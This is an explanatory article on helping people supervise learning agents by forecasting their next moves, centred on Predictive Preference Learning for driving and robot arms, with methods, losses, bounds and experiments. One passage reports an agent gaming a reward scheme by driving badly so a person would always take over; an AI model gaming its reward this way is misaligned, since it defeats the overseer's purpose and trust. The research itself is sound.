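# Forecasting an Agent's Next Moves So That a Person Can Step In Before It Acts Unsafely

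## How a forecast can help a person supervise a learning agent

A learning agent is a program that improves its behaviour from experience or examples. It may drive a car, move a robot arm or operate other software. It learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action for each situation. Early policies are bad, so developers often assign an overseer, a person who watches the agent and can take control. The overseer's corrections then become training data. Some systems also give the overseer a forecast of the agent's states and actions over the next second, few seconds or few steps, so that the overseer can step in before the agent makes a mistake.

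### Learning by trial and learning by copying

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward, so it discovers a disastrous action by taking it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked how an agent could learn this way without a single harmful mistake. They concluded that, for agents with no model of their surroundings, the only method then available was to have a person ready to intervene. In their experiment, a person oversaw an agent for four hours as it played Atari games, and a program then learned to imitate that person's decisions to intervene. The scheme stopped every catastrophe when the catastrophes were simple. They found that harder environments would require an impractical number of hours of human oversight.

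An obvious way to avoid dangerous trials is behavioural cloning, in which an expert demonstrates the task and the policy learns to match the expert's action in each recorded state. But mistakes build up when the policy runs by itself. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples from the edge of the road. When the copied policy drifts a little, it reaches a state the driver never visited, has no example to follow, and errs again. Researchers call such a state out-of-distribution. The gap between the recorded states and the ones the agent reaches is distribution shift, and the build-up of mistakes is compounding error.

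Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard estimate of how mistakes compound when a policy is copied from an expert. Suppose the copied policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. If mistakes never led to further mistakes, the policy would make about Tε of them. Because one mistake can throw off every later step, the worst case is T²ε. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the policy would make about one mistake in the first case and 100 in the second.

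More demonstrations may not help an agent that learns by imitation. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart round a floating track, and extra laps from the human expert did not reduce its falls, because the laps were all alike and none showed a recovery. In a Super Mario game, their expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The program that copied it repeatedly ended up pressed against obstacles and had no example of how to get free. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, cloned a policy from 20,000 steps of human driving in a traffic simulator. The clone never reached the destination in test drives, while the human expert reached it in 95% of them.

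*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that cloning with a different training objective, the logarithmic loss, can remove the extra error that comes with long tasks when the agent picks from a discrete set of actions, such as words or game moves. For continuous actions, such as steering angles and joint movements, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone can have an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps out disturbances. Policies that commit to several actions at a time reduce this error, as do demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states.

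### DAgger, HG-DAgger and what they cost

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), trains the learner on the expert's choices in states the learner itself reaches. First, a policy copied from demonstrations runs, and the expert labels each state it visited with the action they would have taken. The program adds these pairs to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set, and repeats. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

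The worst case also improves, from T²ε to roughly uTε, with ε now measured in states the agent visits. The term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert acts afterwards. It is small when an expert could correct the mistake within a few steps, but if nobody could, it may be as large as T, and the advantage over plain copying disappears. The guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible mistakes, which are the ones an overseer most wants to prevent.

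DAgger does little to prevent unsafe actions during training. In its simplest form, the expert labels states but never controls the agent. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) noted in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* that this does not guarantee safety. They wanted the person in control because people can foresee dangerous states early in training, when the agent has explored too little to do so.

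In *HG-DAgger* ("human-gated" DAgger), by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), the agent acts until the overseer judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The overseer then takes over, steers back to safety without interference and returns control. The program stores the overseer's actions only during these recoveries. On a real car weaving between simulated parked vehicles, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and one road departure, and the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures. Kelly and colleagues warned that this was too little driving to support strong conclusions.

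The method is demanding for the overseer, who has to watch all of training and keep guessing where the agent is heading. The overseer's attention also tends to fade as the agent gets better. Research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* suggests that people monitor highly reliable machines less well than unreliable ones.

People also tend to step in late. Kelly and colleagues themselves ruled out HG-DAgger for settings where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) reports an average delay of two seconds, or about 15 robot actions, for the robot system Sirius. Slow reflexes only partly explain why people are late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) saw overseers notice a mistake and wait to see whether the agent would recover, sometimes until a crash was unavoidable. In *Q-OIL*,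 Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot and found that they stepped in after progress had stalled for a while, rather than at any one bad action. The supervisors' corrections were also often poor.

A late correction can teach an agent the wrong lesson. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an overseer who takes control just before the agent would hit a tree teaches it to avoid trees, and perhaps nothing about staying on course. They measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid, using a program as the overseer and equal amounts of correction data. HG-DAgger's average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones, and runs ended early about three times as often with the longest delays as with the shortest.

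### The loop, with a robot arm

A forecast could ease both problems by reducing how much the person has to guess and allowing them to correct the agent sooner. Systems that use forecasts share a basic loop, though some skip a step or have software do it. In an invented example of this loop, a robot arm is pushing a cup across a table, 2 cm per action, at seven or eight actions a second. The cup is 40 cm from the edge.

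The policy proposes another push, and a predictor forecasts where this leads. The predictor can be a physics simulator, a simple formula or a world model, which is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The forecast's horizon is how far ahead it extends. With a horizon of 20 actions, the forecast ends with the cup at the edge.

The next step is the trigger, the rule or judgement that decides whether control passes to the overseer. If control does not pass, the arm pushes the cup and the loop starts again. In this example, the overseer sees the predicted path on a screen and reaches for the controls. Suppose the arm completes 15 actions before they take over, as with the Sirius operator. By then the cup has moved 30 cm and is 10 cm from the edge. An overseer without the forecast who became alarmed only when the cup was 20 cm from the edge would,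 with the same delay, have taken control after it fell.

During the takeover, the overseer pulls the cup back towards the middle. The program stores each state with the overseer's action, and in some designs it also stores the rejected push. A state with two actions, one marked as better, is a preference pair. Training on this data should make the arm turn earlier next time. Developers often track progress by the intervention rate, the share of training steps in which the overseer has control.

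Stepping in early also has a drawback. The arm never enters the last 10 cm of table, so the overseer never shows it what to do there. Predictive Preference Learning addresses this by also training on the predicted states. A longer forecast would give people more time but be less reliable, because errors cascade in multi-step prediction much as they do in a copied policy (*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, 2018). The driving forecast of Cai and colleagues covers the next second, which is enough only if people react to a line on a screen faster than the Sirius operator's two seconds.

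### Who decides, and how a forecast goes wrong

In the example, the overseer decided when to take over, which makes the design human-gated. In an agent-gated design (roboticists say "robot-gated"), the system decides when to call the person, who can do something else in the meantime. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) defines the overseer's burden as B = C × (L + I), where C is the expected number of switches to human control in an episode, L is the time lost in switching, and I is the number of actions the person takes per intervention. The formula leaves out time spent watching, which is reasonable for an agent-gated system but greatly understates the burden of a human-gated one.

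ThriftyDAgger calls the person when a state looks unfamiliar, measured by disagreement among several copies of the policy, or when the estimated chance of completing the task, which is also learned, is low. Ten people used it to supervise three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The robots performed 80% better than with the next best algorithm, and the people did 58% better at their own task. But the trigger relies on scores and doesn't predict the robot's path, so the scores don't show the overseer what is about to go wrong.

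Software that decides when to call the person can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows both mistakes in one driving comparison, using a trigger based on the policy's uncertainty. When the car in front of a novice agent swerved, the trigger did not call for help, although the human expert wanted to intervene. Later, it called for help on a curve that the agent, by then proficient, was handling well.

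Moving the threshold mostly trades one mistake for the other. When Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold on HG-DAgger's uncertainty measure by a fairly small factor, dangerous stretches of road were marked as safe, and when they lowered it, safe stretches were marked as dangerous. Designers of alarms usually prefer too many warnings to too few. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the usual result, called the "cry wolf" effect, in which most alarms prove false and people respond slowly or stop responding. The evidence for drivers is more mixed. Some simulator studies cited in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that false alarms reduced compliance, while others found that compliance was about the same whatever the false-alarm rate.

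A wrong forecast can lead a person to miss a danger or to step in needlessly. The forecast can be wrong about the world, as when a cup slides further than predicted because the table is wet, or about the agent, as when the policy was about to turn the arm and the forecast left out the turn. The lightweight driving predictor in *Predictive Preference Learning* risks both kinds of error, because Cai and colleagues assume that the agent repeats its current action for ten steps and that all other traffic stands still. It would miss a car about to cut in, and it could predict a collision with a car ahead that is pulling away.

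Correcting a wrong guess about the agent's next action requires access to the policy's own plan, not a better model of physics or traffic. *Foresight* (2026), a failure detector for robot arms, uses such a plan. The policy outputs a short sequence of planned actions, a world model predicts their effects, and software flags the run if a failure score passes a calibrated threshold. Even then, the plan applies only until the policy makes a new one.

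These differences suggest four questions to put to every case.

1. Who reads the forecast? It may be a person looking at a predicted path, or software like Foresight that turns the prediction into a score.
2. Who acts on it? Usually the overseer does. In *UniIntervene++* (2026) a second trained agent decides when to take over, what correction to make and when to give control back, with a person in reserve. A shield, which is a program that replaces unsafe actions, needs no person at all.
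3. What is learned? The policy may copy the correction or train on preference pairs. A runtime monitor, a program that watches an agent at work and raises alarms, may teach it nothing.
4. What happens when the forecast is wrong? A false alarm may cost a few seconds of somebody's time. After a missed danger, it matters whether anyone is still watching.

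## Predictive Preference Learning: showing the overseer where the agent is heading

Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) covers every step, from forecasting the agent's moves to training it on a person's corrections. Cai and colleagues built it at the University of California, Los Angeles. In their main experiment, people teach a car to drive in MetaDrive, a traffic simulator.

The *MetaDrive* simulator (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) assembles roads at random from blocks such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections, so developers can train an agent on one set of maps and test it on another. Other cars follow driving rules and react to the agent's car. The safety tasks add traffic cones and broken-down vehicles to the road, and each collision adds 1 to a running penalty score while the drive continues. At each step, PPL's agent receives 259 numbers, most of them distances to nearby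 objects, and returns two, one for steering and one for acceleration.

### Ten steps at a time

PPL works in blocks of ten steps, which make up one second of driving.

1. The policy proposes an action, such as steering slightly left while accelerating.
2. The predictor calculates where the car would be after each of the next ten steps if it kept repeating that action.
3. The screen shows these positions as a line of dots. Green dots mark a safe path and red dots a path that leads to a collision.
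4. The overseer decides whether to take over for the next ten steps, using a gamepad.
5. If the overseer takes over, the program carries out their actions and stores each one with the state in which they chose it. It also creates preference pairs for the states the agent would have reached. Blue dots show where the overseer's own driving leads.
6. If the overseer does nothing, the agent drives for ten steps and picks a new action at each one.
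7. The policy trains after every step, and when the ten steps are over the program makes a new forecast.

The design is human-gated, but software must check the predicted path for collisions to colour the dots, so the display warns the overseer as well as showing where the agent is heading.

### How much warning the overseer gets

The overseer is supposed to decide before the ten steps begin. Cai and colleagues don't describe the simulator pausing at each forecast, which would make this easy, and their timings leave little time for a pause. At ten steps a second, a training run of 10,000 steps is 1,000 seconds of driving, or nearly 17 minutes, but the run took only 12 minutes. The overseer therefore had about 0.7 seconds of real time per forecast, and the car was probably already moving along the predicted path while they looked at it.

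The timing of the updates shortens the warning further, because each forecast covers one second and is replaced only when that second is over. If the car will hit a cone 0.9 seconds after a forecast appears, the line reaches the cone and the overseer has 0.9 seconds to react. If the collision is 1.1 seconds away, the line stops just short of the cone, and the next forecast shows the collision only a tenth of a second ahead. On average, the line would touch an obstacle about half a second before the car did. Redrawing the line at every step would give nearly the full second each time, and the predictor is easily fast enough for that. An overseer can also extend the line by eye, and much of its value may come from showing the car's direction.

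Members of the same laboratory had earlier doubted that people overseeing a driving agent would have time to look at its next actions drawn on the screen. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes PVP, a method first presented in 2023, which drew the agent's next action only in a simple grid puzzle. In the released code, metadriverse's *pvp*, the person presses a key to approve the agent's move in the puzzle, but a drive continues unless the person pauses it. PPL's line is easier to read than a stream of single actions because it changes once a second and shows their combined effect.

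### What the forecast leaves out

Cai and colleagues built two predictors. The standard one runs the simulator ten steps ahead. Since the agent also drives in that simulator, the forecast uses the correct physics and can include the movements of other cars. No simulator reproduces a real road exactly, so they also tried a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. In the simplest version, the car's heading changes at a rate of v × tan(δ) / w, where v is its speed, δ is the angle of the front wheel and w is the distance between the axles. The program applies this rule ten times and assumes all other traffic stands still.

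When a neural network acted as overseer, the simpler predictor worked almost as well as the simulator. The trained policy reached its destination in 78% of test drives with the predictor and 81% with the simulator. The predictor's assumption that everything around the agent's car stays still may suit MetaDrive, because other cars cannot move very far in a second and many obstacles in the safety tasks never move. The assumption is less safe at junctions. In one of MetaDrive's traffic modes, cars wait at an intersection until the agent's car arrives and then set off, so a bicycle-model forecast made just before they move would show a clear path.

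Both predictors also hold the agent's action fixed, although the real agent chooses again every tenth of a second. In a hypothetical example, a car with 2.5 metres between its axles travels at 10 metres per second, and the agent turns the wheels 5 degrees to make a small correction. Holding that action for a full second would turn the car by 20 degrees and carry it 1.7 metres sideways, probably across the lane line. If the agent straightens the wheels after one step, the car drifts only about 30 centimetres. The overseer would see an alarming predicted path and might take over from an agent that was driving well.

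The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the agent is driving straight now but will swerve in three steps, the forecast shows a straight line of green dots. PPL's instructions made this worse by telling overseers to intervene only when the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. An overseer who followed them strictly would ignore any danger that the line did not show. Cai and colleagues warn that PPL may encourage people to rely too much on automated systems.

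### Forecasting the agent's own choices

A predictor could instead try to predict the agent's choice at each coming step. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared ways of doing this for agents playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto target squares. A separate neural network predicted an agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right.

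Some of the agents planned by trying out moves in a world model before making one. For MuZero, one of these agents, the network correctly predicted 40% of the sequences from the current state and action alone, and 87% when it was also given MuZero's plan. For agents that made no explicit plan, Chung and colleagues ran the policy forward in a world model, picking a new action in each predicted state. With an accurate world model, this worked even better than using a planning agent's plan.

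They then made the world models less accurate, for example by using a smaller network or by making a quarter of the agent's moves fail at random. This generally hurt action predictions based on running the policy forward more than those based on plans. A bad world model puts the agent in out-of-distribution states, where it behaves differently than it would in the real game. Neither approach was consistently more robust for predicting whether the agent would step on a particular square.

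PPL could run its policy forward in the same way. Its standard predictor is already an accurate world model, so the program could use the policy to compute a new action after each predicted step. The bicycle model would need more work, because the policy also needs the distances to surrounding objects from each new position as input. However, keeping the action fixed suits PPL's training method, which treats the repeated action as the mistake that the agent should unlearn.

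### The driving experiment with people

Five university students, who all had driving licences and had played video games, trained the agents. They practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. In the experiment, they first drove one or two episodes entirely by hand, then let the agent drive. After 10,000 training steps, Cai and colleagues tested each policy on new roads without an overseer.

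PPL's policies reached the destination in 76% of test drives after people had controlled the car for 2,900 of the training steps, just under five minutes of simulated driving. PVP's policies succeeded in 46% of test drives after 4,900 human-controlled steps. ThriftyDAgger, which automatically determines when to call the person, succeeded in 45% after 3,200 human-controlled steps.

PVP learns from the same kind of takeover but without a forecast, which makes it a good comparison. It trains a network to score actions. When a person overrides the agent, the person's action gets a score of +1 and the agent's rejected action gets −1. Other actions get 0.99 times the best score available in the next state. This spreads scores back to earlier actions, so an action that leads to a good state ten steps later scores about 0.9. The policy learns to choose the highest-scoring action. When Peng and colleagues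 switched off this spreading of scores in one keyboard test, success fell from 86% to 22%.

They had also tried a simpler scheme that gave the agent a reward of +1 whenever a person was in control. It failed completely because the agent learned to drive badly all the time, so that the person would always take over and it would keep earning the reward.

The 46% for PVP is an early score. In their own experiments, Peng and colleagues trained it for 40,000 steps, and its best policies succeeded in 86% of test drives when people used a keyboard and 92% with a gamepad. PPL learns faster, but the two sets of results do not show that it ends up driving better than a fully trained PVP agent.

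The number of crashes during training would test more directly whether the forecast helps people step in before harm occurs. With PVP and no forecast, there were about 77 crashes in 40,000 steps when people used a keyboard, 21 with a gamepad and 12 with a steering wheel. These figures come from very few runs, but they suggest that the number of crashes depends heavily on the controls. When people drove for 30,000 steps without an agent, they crashed 39 times. The safest of the ordinary reinforcement learning programs had about 1,740 crashes in a million steps, which per step is close to PVP's rate with a keyboard. With a keyboard, then, the overseer reduced the total mainly by making training much shorter.

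Cai and colleagues plot PPL's collision cost per drive over 20,000 training steps but don't give a total to compare with PVP's. Their experiment with people therefore shows that PPL's agents learned more from fewer human actions, but not whether PPL's overseers prevented more crashes.

### A neural network as overseer

Experiments with people are slow and vary a lot from one run to the next, so Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison with a neural network as the overseer. After 20 million steps of training, this network reached the destination in 83% of test drives. It took over from the agent under a fixed rule, for ten steps at a time, whenever the forecast showed a crash or a departure from the road, or when the average predicted speed was too low.

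The table shows the results for PPL and four other methods. IWR is an imitation method that gives different weights to human corrections and the agent's own driving. HACO is a predecessor of PVP.

| Method | Steps controlled by people | Test success | Steps controlled by the network | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 of 10,000 | 76% | 1,200 of 6,000 | 80% |
| PVP | 4,900 of 10,000 | 46% | 2,500 of 10,000 | 56% |
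| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 of 10,000 | 45% | 2,900 of 10,000 | 49% |
| IWR | 5,200 of 10,000 | 23% | 2,700 of 10,000 | 33% |
| HACO | 6,300 of 10,000 | 11% | 2,600 of 10,000 | 36% |

With the network, PPL came within three percentage points of its teacher after 6,000 steps. Cai and colleagues used the same takeover rule for every method, so all the agents had an overseer who acted on the forecast. PPL still beat PVP by 24 points. The forecast's role as a trigger cannot explain that gap, so most of it must come from what PPL does with each correction afterwards. When Cai and colleagues kept the forecast but removed the training on preference pairs, success fell to 42%.

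They also tested PPL on two simulated robot-arm tasks, with a network as overseer that took over when the predicted reward fell below a set threshold. PPL succeeded more often than PVP in both tasks, but the amount of overseer work it saved varied between the two. In wiping a table, PPL reached 80% success with 200 overseer-controlled steps, while PVP reached 58% with 2,300. In placing a metal ring over a peg, PPL reached 51% with 48,000 steps, while PVP reached 35% with 49,000.

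All of these experiments took place in simulation, and success in MetaDrive may not carry over to real roads. When Li and colleagues trained agents on a greater variety of generated maps, the agents drove better on new generated maps but no better in scenes reconstructed from real traffic recordings. In a real car, PPL also could not use its most accurate predictor, and a late takeover could injure someone.

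### Does the display reduce mental effort?

Cai and colleagues write that showing the predicted path significantly reduces the overseer's cognitive burden. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. They measure how often people took control and how well the agent drove afterwards, but not mental effort.

The intervention rate is a poor substitute because it leaves out the time people spend watching. Peng and colleagues asked their five participants to rate how relaxed they felt on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ratings did not follow how much the participants drove. PVP scored 4.7 and IWR 4.5, although in the keyboard driving test people were in control for 37% of the steps with PVP and 79% with IWR. HACO, at 48%, scored only 2.3. Participants blamed jerky and unexpected behaviour for much of their stress. An agent that people rarely correct can still be exhausting to watch if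 it keeps jerking towards the kerb.

*Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured workload more thoroughly for a robot-arm system that hands most of the operator's work to an assistant program. Participants rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. The share of actions people had to perform was nine to ten times smaller than with standard methods, but the average workload score only roughly halved, for example from 56.5 to 25.3 in a simulated basketball task. The system has no forecast display, but the result suggests that the 40% saving in human-controlled steps that Cai and colleagues advertise on their project page may not be a 40% saving in effort.

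The comparison between methods does not isolate the display's effect either. Cai and colleagues say that participants learned how to read the predicted paths, but they don't say whether the paths stayed on the screen when the same people trained agents with PVP and the other methods. If the paths did stay, PPL's advantage must come from its training method. If not, PPL's overseers had both a better display and a better training method, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

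One comparison suggests that the display may help. Over 10,000 steps, PPL needed 41% fewer overseer-controlled steps than PVP when people oversaw the agent, but only 28% fewer when the network did, using the forecast for both methods. The display could explain the larger reduction with people, if only PPL's overseers saw it. But the difference could just as easily arise because the network follows a fixed rule, while people also take over when they dislike how the agent drives, and PPL's agents steered more smoothly than PVP's.

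A fairly small experiment could settle the matter. The same people would train PPL agents once with the line on and once with it off, in random order, and rate their workload after each session. The researchers would also count crashes and record how long before each predicted collision the person took control. Each session takes 12 minutes, so each person could do both in an afternoon.

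## Predictive Preference Learning: training on states the agent never reached

PPL's forecast helps the overseer decide when to take over. The program then reuses the forecast to fill the gap that early takeovers leave in the training data.

### What early takeovers leave out

Suppose the agent is driving at 20 metres per second straight towards a traffic cone. An overseer without a forecast might take control 8 metres from the cone and swerve, while one who can see the predicted path might take control at 18 metres and steer gently round it. The gentle correction is safer, but it leaves the agent with no example of what to do when the car is closer than 18 metres and still pointing at the cone.

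Late takeovers leave the opposite gap, as in the example of the tree. Zhu and colleagues fill it by learning a cost function, which scores how bad each action is. After each takeover in a simple driving simulator, people rated how late they had been, from 1 for a minor slip to 4 for a crash they could not prevent. The program learned to give higher costs to stretches of driving that led to a takeover, and the policy learned to avoid actions with high costs. On a four-lane highway, 34% of the policy's test drives ended in a crash or with the car off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. This method works because the car drove through the states before each takeover. After an early takeover, the car never reaches the missing states, so a program can only predict them.

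An experiment on a real robot arm suggests that both gaps matter. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the overseer a headset that draws the arm's next 1.5 seconds of planned movement in the room. The arm had to pick up a banana, fold a towel, cook a carrot and put a lemon in a drawer. For each task, they collected five episodes of early corrections with the headset and five of later corrections without it, then trained policies by imitation. The average success rate across the four tasks was 37% with late corrections, 40% with early ones, and 52% with a mix of two early episodes and three late ones. Each average covers 100 test runs but only one set of corrections per task, so the difference between 37% and 40% means little. The mixture's lead is large enough to suggest that policies learn different things from early and late corrections.

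Deliberately waiting for mistakes makes the trained policy worse, even when the mistakes are harmless. The arm was trained on so many recoveries that it made them when nothing was wrong. Policies that imitated only late corrections made 214 needless recovery movements in 120 successful runs, while those that imitated only early corrections made 21.

### One correction, several states

PPL tries to teach the agent about the dangerous states without letting it enter them. At every step of a takeover, the program does the following:

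1. It stores the person's action with the current state, for imitation.
2. It asks the policy what it would have done in the same state. The car does not carry out this action.
3. It predicts the next L states if the car kept repeating the agent's action. L is the preference horizon.
4. It creates a preference pair for the current state and for each of the L predicted states. Every pair marks the person's action as better and the agent's action as worse.

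Cai and colleagues set L to 4 for driving, so each step of a takeover produces five pairs. The 2,900 steps that people controlled in the main experiment would have produced about 14,500 pairs.

In the cone example, the car covers 2 metres per step, so the first five pairs describe the car at 18, 16, 14, 12 and 10 metres from the cone. All five recommend the steering the person chose at 18 metres. Nobody knows what the person would have done at 10 metres. Cai and colleagues assume only that the person's action would be more likely than the agent's to prevent the crash.

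The pairs stop well short of the cone because the preference horizon is shorter than the ten-step forecast on the screen. Later pairs may get closer, since the program makes a new prediction from each state on the person's path, but only if the agent's proposals still point towards the cone. The program also marks the agent's proposal as worse at every step of the takeover, even if the danger has passed and the agent would now drive just as the person does.

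### The two losses

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. PPL adds two of them together:

Imitation loss = −average of log π(a_h | s)

Preference loss = −average of log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s̃) − β log π(a⁻ | s̃))

In the imitation loss, s is a state in which the person had control, a_h is the action they took, and π(a_h | s) is the probability the policy gives that action in that state. The average covers all stored human actions. The loss falls as the policy becomes more likely to do what the person did.

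In the preference loss, s̃ is the state in a preference pair, which may be real or predicted. The better action is a⁺ and the worse one is a⁻. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the two actions. All logarithms are natural. The formula comes from Contrastive Preference Optimization, a method for training language models to translate.

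Cai and colleagues used β = 0.1. If, for a single pair, the policy gives the person's action a probability of 0.2 and the agent's original action 0.8, the difference in log probability is log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.386. Multiplying by β gives −0.139, so σ(−0.139) = 0.465 and the loss is −log(0.465) = 0.765. If training swaps the two probabilities, the scaled difference becomes +0.139, σ gives 0.535 and the loss falls to 0.626.

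The table compares the two losses for this pair, assuming it belongs to a real state, where both losses apply. In the last row, the policy has mostly switched to a third action.

| Probability of person's action | Probability of agent's action | Imitation loss | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.609 | 0.765 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.223 | 0.626 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 3.912 | 0.626 |

The swap reduces the imitation loss ten times as much as it reduces the preference loss, so with a small β each pair has only a small effect on the policy. That may be sensible when many of the labels are guesses. The last row shows a weakness of the preference loss. It depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so it can be low even when the policy makes both actions unlikely and does something nobody recommended. The imitation loss penalises this heavily.

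### A bound that explains the trade-off

Cai and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the agent can perform than the person:

J(π_h) − J(π_n) ≤ U / (1 − γ) × [√((ε + 4(βM + log 2) × δ_pref) / (2β) + βM² / 8) + 2 × δ_dist]

J is the total reward that a policy can expect, π_h is the person's policy and π_n is the agent's. PPL never uses a reward in training, so J appears only in this analysis. Rewards count for less the later they arrive, shrinking by a factor γ, slightly below 1, at each step. U is the most that a single choice of action can change the total if the person acts from then on. M limits how decisive the policies are, since neither may make one action more than e^M times as likely as another. The remaining symbols are the three errors:

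- δ_dist, the distribution error, measures how far the states in the preference pairs differ from the states that the agent visits when it runs alone. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.
- δ_pref, the label error, uses the same scale. It measures how far the stored pairs differ from those that would result if the person and the agent each chose a new action in every state.
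- ε, the optimisation error, is the agent's preference loss minus the loss that the person's own policy would have.

A longer preference horizon L should reduce the distribution error, because the pairs cover more of the places the agent might drift to. But it also increases the label error, because the person's action gets more out of date with each predicted step. For example, steering that avoids the cone from 18 metres away may hit it from 10 metres away. The best L balances the two errors.

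The bound is too loose to help much with choosing L in practice. Suppose M = 3, β = 0.1, the label error is 10% and the other two errors are zero. The label error then contributes 1.99 under the square root and the βM² / 8 term contributes 0.11, so the expression in square brackets is √2.10, or about 1.45. The definition of U already ensures that the agent falls short by at most U / (1 − γ), which corresponds to a bracket of 1, so with these numbers the theorem adds no guarantee beyond this one.

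The bracket drops below 1 only if the label error is under about 4.5%. At 10% label error, it is at least about 1.18 for any β. M = 3 is also a generous assumption, because it means that no action is more than about 20 times as likely as any other, and a driver like that would be very indecisive. A larger M makes the bound even looser.

MetaDrive's continuous states and actions create a further difficulty. A finite list of exact states has almost no overlap with a continuous distribution, so the distribution error would be close to 1 however much data the program collected, and so would the label error. The theorem is better read as an explanation of which factors favor a larger or smaller L, and experiments have to determine how strong each factor is.

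### Removing one part at a time

Cai and colleagues tested variants of PPL in driving, using a neural network as the overseer and 10,000 training steps for each.

| Version | Steps controlled by overseer | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| Full PPL | 1,800 | 81% |
| DPO as the preference loss | 1,600 | 80% |
| Bicycle model as the predictor | 1,900 | 78% |
| Random action in place of the overseer's, in each pair | 2,200 | 45% |
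| Imitation loss only | 2,000 | 42% |
| Random action in place of the agent's, in each pair | 2,300 | 38% |
| Overseer's action copied onto predicted states as a target to imitate | 1,900 | 36% |
| IPO as the preference loss | 2,600 | 35% |
| SLiC-HF as the preference loss | 3,000 | 32% |
| Preference loss only | 5,800 | 4% |

Without the imitation loss, the agent almost never reached its destination, and the overseer had to drive for more than half of the training. This is consistent with the policy learning to avoid its old actions without learning what to do instead.

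The most informative version copies the overseer's action onto predicted states and trains the agent to imitate it. It uses the same states and recommended actions as full PPL but leaves out the agent's rejected action. Its success rate was 36%, no better than ignoring the predicted states altogether. Copied corrections therefore seem to be useful only when the agent learns to prefer them to the rejected action, not when it imitates them directly. For example, the overseer's steering may be wrong 10 metres from the cone but still be better than going straight ahead.

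The loss formula matters as much as the preference pairs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which is popular for training language models, worked as well as PPL's loss, but it needs a reference policy, which Cai and colleagues trained on 10,000 extra steps of expert driving. Two other preference losses, IPO and SLiC-HF, did worse than imitation alone. Cai and colleagues do not explain why, so a developer who uses a different preference loss cannot count on getting PPL's results. Differences of a few points in the table may be due to chance, since success rates for the main methods typically varied by 4 to 15 points between training runs.

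### How far to copy, and how wrong the forecast can be

In driving, success rose as Cai and colleagues increased L from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. The best value, 4, covers less than half a second. L doesn't need to be tuned very precisely, because with L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000.

They also used L = 4 for wiping a table and L = 6 for placing a metal ring over a peg. Steps in different tasks cover different amounts of movement, so one value need not suit them all. Finding a good value means repeating the training several times. When people oversee the training, this could use up much of the effort PPL saves.

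To test how much PPL depends on accurate forecasts, Cai and colleagues added random noise to every predicted state and measured its size relative to the state. PPL still beat all the other methods with noise of up to 25% in driving and table wiping, and up to 12.5% in the ring task. This standard is lenient when PPL's lead is large, because its performance can fall a long way before another method overtakes it. Without noise, PPL led PVP by 25 points in driving and 22 in wiping, but only 16 in the ring task, so a smaller drop would erase its lead there.

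Random noise is also a mild error, because it points in a different direction each time and partly averages out over thousands of pairs. The bicycle model's mistakes about other traffic are more systematic, yet using the model lowered PPL's result by only 3 points. This small drop is better evidence of robustness than the noise test, at least for forecasts this short in MetaDrive's traffic.

### When the correction is wrong, or stops being right

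PPL assumes that the person's action is correct when they take it and remains better than the agent's over the next L steps. Cai and colleagues list the first part as a limitation, since real people can be inconsistent or choose poorly. The bound does not cover this problem, because it compares the agent with the person, not with the best possible driver. The agents that learned from a neural network scored 2 to 9 points below that network in all three tasks.

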